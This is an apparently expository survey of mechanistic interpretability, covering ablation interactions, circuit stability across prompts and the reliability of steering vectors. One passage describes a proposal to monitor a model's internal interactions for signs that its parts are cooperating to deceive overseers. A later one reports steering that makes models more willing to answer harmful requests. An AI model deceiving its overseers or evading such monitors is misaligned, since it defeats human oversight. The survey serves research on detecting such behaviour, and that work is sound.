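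Although the coefficients are averages over networks with more than a thousand filters missing, they also proved useful in a nearly intact network. Shah and colleagues used them to choose eight of ResNet-50's filters to ablate to make it forget the class "chain-link fence". Accuracy on that class fell from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy changed little.

There's some evidence that accounting for interactions helps in choosing which components of a language model to prune. *ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for a small number of important interactions among attention heads and uses them to decide which heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prune. On history questions from the MMLU benchmark, the resulting models were consistently more accurate than models pruned using a linear regression. Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for a much larger share of the fitted effects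 in the last layers than in the first. The test covered only one subject and three groups of three layers, so it's unclear how much interactions matter for pruning in general.

### The price of averaging

Averaging over many combinations need not take many more runs than single ablations, at least for additive models. Ablating the filters of ResNet-50 one at a time takes 22,720 runs. The regression used 100,000, but Shah and colleagues report that it still beat the alternatives with two to five times fewer. Exact Shapley or Banzhaf values for the heads of GPT-2 small, however, would require 2¹⁴⁴ runs per prompt, so researchers have to estimate them by sampling.

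A more serious drawback is that the runs come from networks that nobody uses. A language model with half its heads missing may produce nonsense, and a head's average effect then largely describes how it changes nonsensical output. Lowering the ablation probability makes the networks more realistic, but they then rarely lack the particular heads whose absence would activate a backup. Shah and colleagues say explicitly that their regression predicts the response to unfamiliar activations of this kind, which isn't the same as removing a component.

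The two rows of DNABERT-2 show signs of this. When Tzanakakis and colleagues halved both rows instead of zeroing them, the interaction was 0.0528 rather than 2.0118. If the interaction grew in proportion to how much of each row was missing, halving both would have produced a quarter of 2.0118, or about 0.50. The actual value is roughly a tenth of that, so most of the interaction appears only when the intervention is severe. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can make a model fail nonlinearly.

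They found an even stranger case in layer 7 of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Ablating row 161 raised the loss by 287.2%, and ablating row 749 raised it by 2.2%, but ablating both raised it by only 2.1%. So when row 161 is already ablated, ablating row 749 lowers the loss by 285.1 percentage points, which almost completely undoes the harm. A bug in restoring the weights would also produce a cancellation like this, so they repeated all the measurements with a separate implementation and got the same values. If row 161 is ablated half the time, the average effect of ablating row 749 is (2.2 − 285.1)/2, or a fall in loss of about 141 percentage points. A researcher who relied on this average would delete row 749 to improve the model, but deleting only that row raises the loss by 2.2%.

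MacLeod and colleagues, who worked on this mostly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose averaging over backgrounds that come from real data. They use resample ablation and split the output into the overall mean, a term for each component and a term for each interaction. For the product of x and y, with means μₓ and μᵧ, the terms on a particular input are

- the mean of xy over the data
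- (x − μₓ)μᵧ, the contribution of x at an average y
- (y − μᵧ)μₓ, the contribution of y at an average x
- (x − μₓ)(y − μᵧ) minus the covariance of x and y, the interaction

If x and y are independent, the covariance is zero and the interaction has the same form as the remainder in the two-gene example. Under this scheme, to claim that a component or interaction doesn't matter is to claim that dropping its terms leaves a good approximation, which a researcher can test. MacLeod and colleagues also hope to use the scheme for monitoring, by recording a model's interactions on inputs that people have checked and treating a new interaction in deployment as a warning sign. It might mean, for instance, that parts of the model are cooperating to deceive their overseers. Resample ablation still risks spoofing, though.

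### One number per pair

Measuring pairwise interactions doesn't remove the dependence on context, because the interaction between two components can depend on a third. An example is a function of three binary inputs that returns 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. When the third input is 0, the interaction between the first two is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. When the third is 1, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +2. The average of these two values is zero, even though the first two inputs interact strongly in both cases.

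Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, use this function to show how scores that assign one signed number to each pair can mislead. Some standard scores give every pair zero, which hides the three-way dependence. Others spread it over the pairs as values of plus or minus 1/4, which suggests pairwise interactions where there are none. They note that their proof covers only functions like this one, where all the interaction is among three or more inputs.

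They suggest recording a component's range of effects instead of its average. They measure the component's gain, which is how much its presence reduces the loss, in the context where it helps least, the context where it helps most, and the context where everything else is ablated. The smallest gain is the component's unique contribution. The gain when it is alone minus the smallest gain is its redundancy, and the largest gain minus the gain when it is alone is its synergy. If we treat the two rows of DNABERT-2 as the whole system, row 264 has a unique contribution of 0.0218, a redundancy of 2.0118 and no synergy. Either row can provide most of the reduction in loss without the other, which can't be inferred from the average of 1.03.

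In the IOI circuit, this method separates redundant backup heads from heads that work in combination. The name mover L9H6 has a negative unique contribution, so it makes the prediction worse in at least one context. This agrees with the negative noising effect that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the same head.

But the computation required grows steeply with the number of components. Finding the exact smallest and largest gains requires testing every combination. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads (1,024 combinations), but it is infeasible for 144. If researchers test only a sample of contexts, the true minimum may be lower than the observed one, so a component can look more uniquely useful than it is. The minimum and maximum are also more sensitive than averages to broken networks, since a single unusual combination can set either one.

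### Searching for combinations

Other methods search for combinations that work well or badly, without averaging over all of them. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjust all the gates together to maximize the model's performance on a task. They do this twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. A head helps if its gate stays near 1 despite the pressure towards 0, interferes if its gate stays near 0 despite the pressure towards 1, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the pressure both times. Fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

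The results vary a lot between fits. Nam and colleagues ran ten fits for each combination of model and task, using four Llama 3 models. On syntax tasks, 68–73% of heads helped in at least one fit, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. Between 51% and 59% interfered in at least one fit. The two percentages sum to at least 119% in every model, so at least 19% of heads must have helped in one fit and interfered in another. Results on maths tasks were more stable, with 18–38% of heads helping in all ten fits.

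Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation between fits may just come from the fitting process, which can stop at different solutions by chance. In either case, an average over the ten fits would describe many heads poorly. When Nam and colleagues compared their results with the heads that earlier patching studies identified, they used each head's highest score across fits, so that a head would count if it belonged to any sufficient circuit.

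In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use combinations of ablations to define the components themselves. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and train a second network to predict which pieces matter for each token. They require the model's output to stay the same when they ablate the other pieces in any combination, fully or partly.

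A much weaker test would require only that the model still work with all the unimportant pieces removed at once. In SmolLM2, removing rows 161 and 749 together does little harm, so the weaker test could classify both as unimportant. The stricter test would rule this out, because removing row 161 alone nearly quadruples the loss. Redundant pieces are harder to handle, even with the stricter test. For a pair like the one in DNABERT-2, marking one row as important would be enough to pass. Because the method favours marking as few pieces as possible, it could leave the other row marked as unimportant even though it is nearly a full substitute.

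Braun and colleagues can't test every combination of ablations, so they train on random ones and on ones found by searching for the combination that does the most damage. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 matter for any one token. The original model has a loss of 2.71. With random ablations of the unimportant pieces, the loss is 2.84, which is about the loss the original model had 27% of the way through its training.

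The search for damaging combinations gives a much less favourable picture. The table shows how far the model's predictions move from the original's, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

| Steps of search for the worst combination | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Ablating a typical random combination of the components has little effect on the model's predictions, but ablating certain combinations completely destroys them. Braun and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't hold up against every search for such harmful combinations, and it isn't clear how many search steps it should withstand. A long enough search may find combinations of tiny errors unrelated to how the model normally works.

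## What does an average over prompts hide?

Most ablation studies average over prompts rather than over combinations of ablated components, but each prompt puts the rest of the network in a different state. How much a name mover head matters for one sentence depends on how strongly the S-inhibition heads turn its attention away from the subject, and on how much other heads contribute to the answer. Interactions between components therefore also show up as variation in one component's effect across prompts.

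Some of this variation comes from differences in how much a component writes on each prompt. Even if a head's contribution simply adds to everything else, zeroing the head has twice the effect on a prompt where it writes twice as much. A researcher can remove this cause by adding the same vector to the activations on every prompt. If the output still changes by different amounts, the vector's effect depends on the rest of the network. In both cases, the mean doesn't show how much the effect varies.

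### A feature for one word order

IOI sentences come in two orders. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the names and the answer follow the pattern ABBA, where A is the right answer. Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which follows BABA. The standard dataset mixes the two.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal research note, describes a learned feature in an attention layer's output that seemed important for this task. Causal analysis on the whole dataset supported this, but the feature's activations showed that it was involved only in the BABA sentences.

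Suppose an intervention raises the logit difference by an average of 2 on one set of prompts and has no effect on another set of the same size. The average effect over both sets is 1. A researcher who checks only whether the average is above zero will conclude that the intervention works on the combined dataset, although it does nothing on half of it. A significance test won't reveal the mistake, because the average is in fact above zero.

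The average is correct here, but the researcher applies it too widely. The note's author still expects the circuit around the feature to be real, but hasn't rigorously tested this.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence that the two orders need separate treatment. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, they extracted a circuit from each prompt separately and found that the IOI circuits form distinct clusters that depend on the structure of the prompt. Heads receive systematically different signals in different clusters, which correspond to different ways of identifying the indirect object. When they ran the task in several languages, the model reused components, but the signals those components received were often specific to one language. An average effect per head would miss this, because a head can matter equally in two clusters while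 responding to different information in each.

### Faithful on average

The standard test of a whole circuit has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues reported that when everything outside the IOI circuit is ablated, 87% of the full model's logit difference remains on average.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that few individual prompts had faithfulness scores close to 100%. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and several outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. BABA prompts scored systematically higher than ABBA prompts. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and they asked researchers to report the worst case as well as the average.

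The 87% is a ratio of two averages, which is not the same as an average of ratios. Two invented prompts show how far apart these can be:

| | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Percentage recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% |
| Average | 2.05 | 2.0 | 538% |

Dividing the average logit differences gives 2.0/2.05, or 98%, which makes the circuit look excellent only because its errors almost cancel. Its logit difference is 1.0 too low on the first prompt and 0.9 too high on the second. Averaging the percentages instead gives 538%, which makes the circuit look terrible. The second prompt's percentage is huge only because the full model barely preferred either name there, and the circuit's error is actually slightly smaller than on the first prompt.

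Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) that this kind of division explains most of the extreme scores. They tested GPT-2 small and another small model on IOI, subject-verb agreement and a task about years. The worst scores usually came from prompts where the full model's preference was close to zero, although the actual gap between circuit and model tended to be larger where the preference was strong. Scores for individual prompts were also erratic. For one sentence, the circuit's relative error rose from 27% with 31 connections to around 8,000% in a larger circuit.

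A score of 10,000% is weak evidence that a circuit has failed, because a small denominator can produce a score that large. Small denominators are a less convincing explanation for the wide spread in the middle half of the scores, and they don't explain why one word order scores higher than the other.

### More prompts don't narrow the spread

Suppose that ablating a component lowers the logit difference by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across prompts. If the effects are normally distributed, zero is half a standard deviation from the mean, so ablation helps on about 31% of prompts by raising the logit difference.

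Running more prompts makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between prompts. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts, so it is 0.2 with 100 prompts and 0.02 with 10,000. With the larger sample, the researcher can be confident that the average effect is between about 0.96 and 1.04. The standard deviation across prompts is still 2, and the effect still has the opposite sign from the average on 31% of them.

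The mean and standard deviation together don't determine how often the effect has the opposite sign from the mean. A component with an effect of 5 on one prompt in five and no effect on the rest also has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, but its effect is never negative. A histogram of the effects on individual prompts would distinguish the two components.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much effects vary across prompts for the edges of GPT-2 small, where an edge is the connection from one component's output to one later component's input. They patched each edge separately on each prompt, so the individual effects were exact. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. If the effects were normally distributed, such an edge's effect would reverse on only about 2% of prompts,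 so reversals are considerably more common in the example with 31% than for a typical edge in their data.

The effects of whole heads can vary more across prompts, relative to their averages. This was true of the pure effects of most heads in the IOI circuit, although some of those averages are so close to zero that almost any variation exceeds them.

Patching every edge takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching. Méloux and colleagues found that the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean. The exact effects vary less relative to their means, so much of the extra spread is approximation error. When an edge's estimated effect changes sign between prompts, its exact effect may not.

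### Unstable averages and unstable circuits

Researchers usually build a circuit by averaging each edge's score over a dataset and keeping the edges with the largest averages. A small change in an edge's average can therefore determine whether the edge is included. If the cut-off is 0.100, an edge that averages 0.101 on one sample of prompts and 0.099 on another is in the first circuit but not the second.

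Méloux and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by picking prompts at random with replacement (a bootstrap) and found a circuit for each. They then compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

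| Source of the datasets | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap of one dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561 and about 88% at 0.79. Actual new datasets produced much more similar circuits than the bootstrap did, which is odd because a bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing a new dataset. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that specific edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust. But the three conditions also differ a lot in circuit error, so they may not be directly comparable.

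Many of the circuits were also poor. On IOI, the circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. A method's failure to find the same circuit twice is less worrying when the circuits it finds are poor.

How scores are combined also mattered. On the task about years, using the median instead of the sum reduced a circuit's overlap with a reference circuit from 0.571 to 0.086. Skewed effects would produce this kind of disagreement. For example, a component with an effect of 5 on one prompt in five and 0 on the others has a mean effect of 1 and a median effect of 0.

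Better methods can reduce the instability that comes from estimation. The usual gradient method multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient between the corrupted and clean prompts. Wu and colleagues instead weight the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves in that step. Their circuits overlapped across samples of 1,000 prompts at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeatedly deletes random parts of the dataset, keeps only the components that reliably stay in the circuit, and leaves borderline ones undecided. In 40 repetitions on each of 100 image classes, its circuits were highly stable.

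Neither method removes, or is meant to remove, real variation between prompts. A component that always matters on the same fifth of prompts will have a steady average and appear in the circuit for nearly every resampled dataset.

### New prompts

An average measured precisely on one dataset can be wrong for another. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task and compared the circuits across sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. In one case, they patched a circuit taken from one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs.

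They conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase the task in countless ways. Training a model so that most of its weights are zero makes circuits smaller, but it didn't clearly merge the circuits for different prompt templates.

However, two circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same computation, especially in a network with many redundant parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a circuit found on one kind of input works on another. When the inputs differed in how common their words were, circuits transferred well, with an efficiency of 0.81 to 0.99. For comparison, the paper also tests models trained to have two mechanisms. Depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, these models had to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall one memorised during training. Circuits transferred well between prompts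 with the same cue but poorly between prompts with different cues. This is good evidence that the test can detect separate mechanisms, though changing how common the words are is a smaller change than rewriting the sentence.

Some parts also stay the same when the prompts change considerably. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares prompts that give examples of a task with prompts that give instructions. When the task is to name a country's capital, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words related to cities with both kinds of prompt. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) finds that a concept such as toxicity has a core set of features shared across prompts, while its more peripheral features differ between prompts. Averaging over varied prompts may therefore be a reasonable way to find the shared core but a poor way to study the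 features that vary.

### What claims an average supports

In a February 2026 position paper, *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues use Pearl's distinction between association (two things occur together), intervention (changing one changes the other) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this particular case) to explain what ablation and patching studies can show. These studies usually provide interventional evidence, in the form of an average change in behaviour over a set of prompts.

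One of their examples is L9H6, a name mover head. If patching it changes the output on a set of IOI prompts, this shows that intervening on the head changes IOI behaviour under the tested conditions, but not that the head is the mechanism for the task or that the result will hold for all IOI-like prompts. Generalising to other prompts is a matter of transportability, the conditions under which a causal effect found in one population also holds in another.

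Joshi and colleagues estimate that between 47% and 54% of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers could be read as stronger than their evidence. Language models did most of the classification and their labels agreed only moderately, so the estimate is rough.

A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so the effect on that patient is never observed. In a network, running the same prompt with and without an intervention shows its exact effect on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues restrict claims about single cases, and hold that a full counterfactual also requires a model of what stays fixed when the component changes. But a researcher who only wants to know what an ablation does to a particular prompt can get the answer from the two runs, and averaging over prompts would discard it.

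Averages are still useful for many questions because those questions are about distributions. Suppose a company wants to delete a head to save computation and cares about the model's total error over a million requests. The total change in error is a million times the average change, whether the harm is spread evenly or 31% of requests improve. Joshi and colleagues accept a version of this argument, since they define a feature's global importance as an average over a reference distribution.

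This reply works only if the tested prompts resemble the requests, because the average changes with the mixture of contexts. A researcher who knows a feature's effect for each of the two word orders can recalculate the average for any mixture of them, but reweighting cannot give the effect for a template that was not in the data.

An average is also a sound basis for a decision only if errors matter in proportion to their size. If an ablation makes one answer in a thousand dangerous and slightly improves the rest, a small positive average is the wrong basis for a decision.

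### Splitting the data

The simplest remedy is to report the spread along with the mean, as *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* recommends. It found steering vectors that moved a significant fraction of examples the wrong way while the average rose smoothly. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues suggest at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively propose an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

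A large spread doesn't show which factor makes the effect vary. A researcher who suspects a particular factor, such as word order, can calculate how much of the variance it explains. Suppose effects average 2 on BABA prompts and 0 on ABBA prompts, with an overall standard deviation of 2. The difference between the orders contributes a variance of 1 out of a total of 4, so word order explains a quarter of the variation. The other three quarters is variation among prompts with the same order, so even a separate average for each order would be far from the effect on many prompts.

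Splitting the prompts again and again until the variation disappears can turn up factors that don't matter. If someone tests 20 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks important. The note warns about this, and also about removing prompts from the dataset until the variance is low, which can make almost any effect look consistent.

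The standard protection is to choose the factors before looking at the results, or to find them in one half of the data and test them on the other. Word order and sentence template are easy to specify in advance because researchers set them when generating the prompts. Testing clusters derived from the circuits requires new prompts and a rule for assigning each one to a cluster without first measuring the effect being tested.

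Wu and colleagues suggest going further and defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. Effects should vary less within such a task. But each task then has one circuit by definition, and the definition helps predict the effect on a new prompt only if we can tell from the prompt which task it belongs to. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method for doing this exists yet.

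## How far does an average steering effect predict what steering will do?

Ablation takes away something the network was computing. Steering adds a vector of the researcher's choosing, and this vector is usually an average itself. To steer a model towards refusing requests, for example, a researcher records the residual stream at one layer on some prompts that the model refuses and some that it answers, and subtracts one mean from the other:

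v = mean activation with the behaviour − mean activation without it

In later runs she adds αv to the stream at that layer, where α is the steering strength. She measures how far the output moves on a set of test prompts and reports the mean. So she averages twice, first to compute the vector and then to report its effect.

### What the two averages leave open

For a weak push, the effect on prompt i is approximately

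α gᵢ · v

where gᵢ is the gradient, which gives the output's rate of change as the stream moves in each direction. Every prompt gets the same v, but gᵢ depends on the context, so the effect can be large on one prompt and negative on another. The average effect is α ḡ · v, where ḡ is the mean gradient. We could add anything perpendicular to ḡ to the vector without changing this average.

Very different steering vectors can have about the same average effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports adding random perpendicular directions to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment. Over 100 test prompts, the results differed from those of the original vectors by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in a Llama model and 0.13 in a Qwen model. Differences below 0.2 counted as negligible. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors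 in Language Models*, Joschka Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built seven vectors for each behaviour, one per prompt format. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between two vectors for the same behaviour it was as low as 0.07, yet the formats performed about equally well. A good average effect is therefore weak evidence that a vector is the direction the network itself uses for the behaviour.

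Using an averaged steering vector doesn't always make much difference. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), vectors tailored to each prompt worked in the same layers as averaged ones.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured steering effects on individual prompts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, where one option shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each prompt, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured the logit difference between the two options, and fitted a line whose slope they call steerability. Every behaviour had some prompts with a negative slope, and on several datasets almost half of the prompts had one.

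Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the data so that the answer showing the behaviour was "A" as often as "B", but many vectors still worked better when the desired answer was a particular letter. Balancing removes the letter's influence from the average vector, but the rest of the network still responds to the letter, so the effect of steering on each prompt still depends on it.

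Braun and colleagues repeated the test on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 500 test prompts for each. Steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. These counts include any fall, however small, so they don't measure how often the model's answer changed. Llama-2 is from 2023, and the share may differ for newer models.

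Steering is much more reliable for some behaviours than for others. Each training pair has its own difference in activations, and v is the mean of these differences. If half of them are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), the mean is (1, 0), which points 45 degrees away from all of them. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better, and on more prompts, when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along v. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) concludes that a single fixed vector is too simple for behaviours that the network doesn't represent along one line.

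*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship across 50 behaviours between how far apart the two sets of activations were and how well steering worked. This seems to contradict Braun and colleagues' result, but they measured the gap relative to the spread within each set, while the 2025 paper measured only the size of the gap. Two sets of activations can overlap even when their means are far apart. The studies also scored success differently, so the difference in how they measured the gap may not be the whole explanation.

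Average effects can also be small because the model already shows the behaviour, rather than because the steering vector is weak. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3-8B towards 53 traits and had another model score the outputs from 0 to 100. They classed 28 traits as steerable and 24 as natural. A trait was natural if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 and steering added no more than 10 points. All nine traits connected with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural, and steering raised their scores by 3.8 points on average. The average gain for 19 general traits, such as sarcasm, was 21.4 points.

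### Doubling the strength

If the push is stronger, we need another term:

output ≈ unsteered output + α g · v + ½ α² vᵀHv

H is the same kind of curvature matrix as in the bound on the interaction between a head and its bypass. The average effect over prompts has the form aα + bα², where α is the steering strength. Doubling α doubles the average effect only if b is zero.

A measurement at one strength can't separate a from b. Suppose the average effect at strength 1 is 1.0. The effect at strength 2 is 1.6 if a = 1.2 and b = −0.2, but 3.6 if a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. With the first pair of values, the effect would peak at strength 3 and change sign beyond 6, though an expansion with only two terms is unlikely to be accurate that far out. The steerability slope can't be used to estimate b either, because Tan and colleagues used strengths symmetric around zero, which cancels the α² term out of the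 fitted slope.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives how word probabilities change with steering strength in a simplified model whose logits are linear in the activations. Even in this model, most words associated with the target concept become more likely, peak, and then become less likely as a few words come to dominate. The peak comes at a different strength for each prompt. The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases. The paper reports mostly the same shapes in eleven real language models, although punctuation sometimes dominated instead of related words.

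They also prove that very strong steering makes a transformer's output independent of the prompt, because normalisation leaves only the steering direction. The effect on a prompt is then a fixed output minus the model's unsteered output, so effects vary between prompts only because the unsteered outputs do.

In the simplified model, steering with a small strength α raises the loss on ordinary text in proportion to α². The increase has no linear term because training has already brought the loss to a minimum. The intended effect usually does have a linear term, so weak steering can be useful with little damage.

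*GEMS* (2026) gives figures for a language model steered in three directions at once. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and its logarithm is the loss:

| Strength | Perplexity | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 0.39 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 1.90 |
| 0.20 | 9,091 | 6.41 |
| 1.00 | 644,766 | 10.67 |
| 2.00 | 719,502 | 10.78 |

If the increase in loss were proportional to α², doubling the steering strength α would multiply it by 4. The increase grows by a factor of 4.9 from α = 0.05 to 0.10, and by 3.4 from 0.10 to 0.20. It hardly grows between 1 and 2, as we would expect once the output has stopped depending on the prompt.

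Some behaviours respond less regularly to steering strength. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew until the output suddenly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools got worse at intermediate strengths and settled into a new behaviour at high ones. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the model's normal behaviour, and no strength produced the intended change.

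The same steering strength can also mean different doses, because vectors differ in length. In that study, the deference vector collapsed the output at strength 3 and the autonomy vector didn't. The paper attributes this to direction as well as size, but the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the comparison doesn't separate the two. *Genesis Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by giving all its vectors unit length. It finds that the dose needed to flip a typical prompt between refusal and compliance varies little between vectors. Without the rescaling, longer vectors would have looked more efficient because they would have needed less strength to reach the same dose.

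At high steering strengths, the average may not cover all the prompts. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) steered simulated people towards gratitude or a sense of lacking control, and the measured feeling changed steadily with strength. At the highest strength, however, only 72% of outputs for one feeling and 77% for the other were readable enough to score, and the reported averages cover only those outputs. They certainly overstate how often steering was usable, and they understate how far it moved the model if it was most effective where it also made the text unreadable.

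### Two vectors at once

Suppose we add αu and βv at the same layer. The expansion then contains the two separate effects plus a cross term, which is the interaction:

joint effect − effect of αu − effect of βv ≈ αβ uᵀHv

Perpendicular vectors can interfere, though researchers often hope they won't. Even when u and v are perpendicular, uᵀHv can be large because later layers may combine them. If H is zero, the effects add up exactly, however much the vectors overlap.

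Overlap between steering vectors causes a different problem. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between vectors for a casual and an empathetic tone, and −0.45 between vectors for concise and expert. If both vectors in a pair have length 1, adding them moves the residual stream 1.46 units along each vector in the first pair, but only 0.55 in the second. This over- and undershooting is additive, so a researcher could predict it by measuring each vector's effect on both traits. *PERSONA* (2026) took such measurements and found that steering towards nervousness raised carelessness 18% as much as it raised nervousness.

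Most experiments on combined steering don't compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B towards all 171 pairs of 19 traits, each at full strength, and compared each trait's score with its score when steered alone. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, in 67 one stayed strong while the other lost more than 20 points, and in 40 both lost more than 20. These results show that two traits often can't be set independently, but they don't measure the interaction. If a sarcasm vector alone lowers optimism by 30 points, steering towards both traits will produce less optimism than steering towards optimism alone, even if the effects are additive.

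Some of the 40 failures may have occurred because the combined steering was too strong. Each vector was already at its maximum strength, and adding two perpendicular vectors of equal length shifts the residual stream 41% further than either does alone. Steering with one vector at 1.41 times its maximum strength would show how much of the loss comes from combining the vectors rather than from the larger shift. Collapse occurred only when the model showed neither trait by default.

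Steering vectors tuned individually can still work poorly together. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned the layer and strength for each trait and tried four ways of combining the vectors. Trait expression still dropped by at least 15%, and one trait often dominated. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had better results when they added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. In four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, they could change the output language while making the model either more concise or more willing to answer harmful requests. Combinations were less reliable at layers where the vectors overlapped more.

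Steering at different layers doesn't remove the interaction, because the later vector acts on a state that the earlier one has already changed, as *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) points out. Kang and colleagues also tested only whether both behaviours appeared in relevant text, not whether the joint effect equalled the sum of the separate effects. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) did test this, but with cues about the user in the prompt rather than steering vectors. It compared prompts containing neither cue, either cue or both, and found almost no amplification beyond the sum.

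### Steering only when a feature is present

A researcher can make steering depend on the context by choosing a detector direction c and a threshold, then adding αv only when c · h, the dot product of c with the activation h, exceeds the threshold. This could steer a model towards refusal when a request looks harmful and let it run normally otherwise.

Steering a prompt that lacks the feature raises the loss without any benefit. As an invented example, suppose 5% of prompts are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly fires on 2% of the rest. Steering only when the detector fires then affects 6.4% of all prompts. If the benefit is about the same on every harmful prompt and the damage is about the same on every prompt, this keeps 90% of the benefit of steering every prompt, with about 6% of the damage. The relevant average is then over the prompts that set off the detector,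 and steering may still shift those in different directions.

When a conditional method reduces side effects, its detector may account for only part of the reduction. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) steered randomly chosen tokens in Gemma 2-2B, and perplexity and repetition fell as the share of steered tokens fell. So a conditional method should at least do better than a random one that steers equally often. It should also do better than steering everywhere at a lower strength. If the benefit is proportional to the steering strength α and the damage to α², halving the strength everywhere leaves half the benefit and a quarter of the damage, while steering a random half of the tokens at full strength leaves half of each. A good detector does better than either because it keeps the benefit and skips the half of the tokens where steering doesn't help.

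### Reading a feature and changing it

The detector and the steering vector can point in different directions. Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first is t + n, where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and n is unrelated noise. The second is n/3. Subtracting three times the second number from the first cancels the noise and recovers t exactly. But if later layers use only the first number, steering along this detector's direction, (1, −3), mostly changes a number they ignore. A push of length 1 moves the first number by only 0.32. The difference between the mean activations for true and false statements lies entirely along the first number, because the noise averages out, so a push of the same length in that direction moves the first number by 1.

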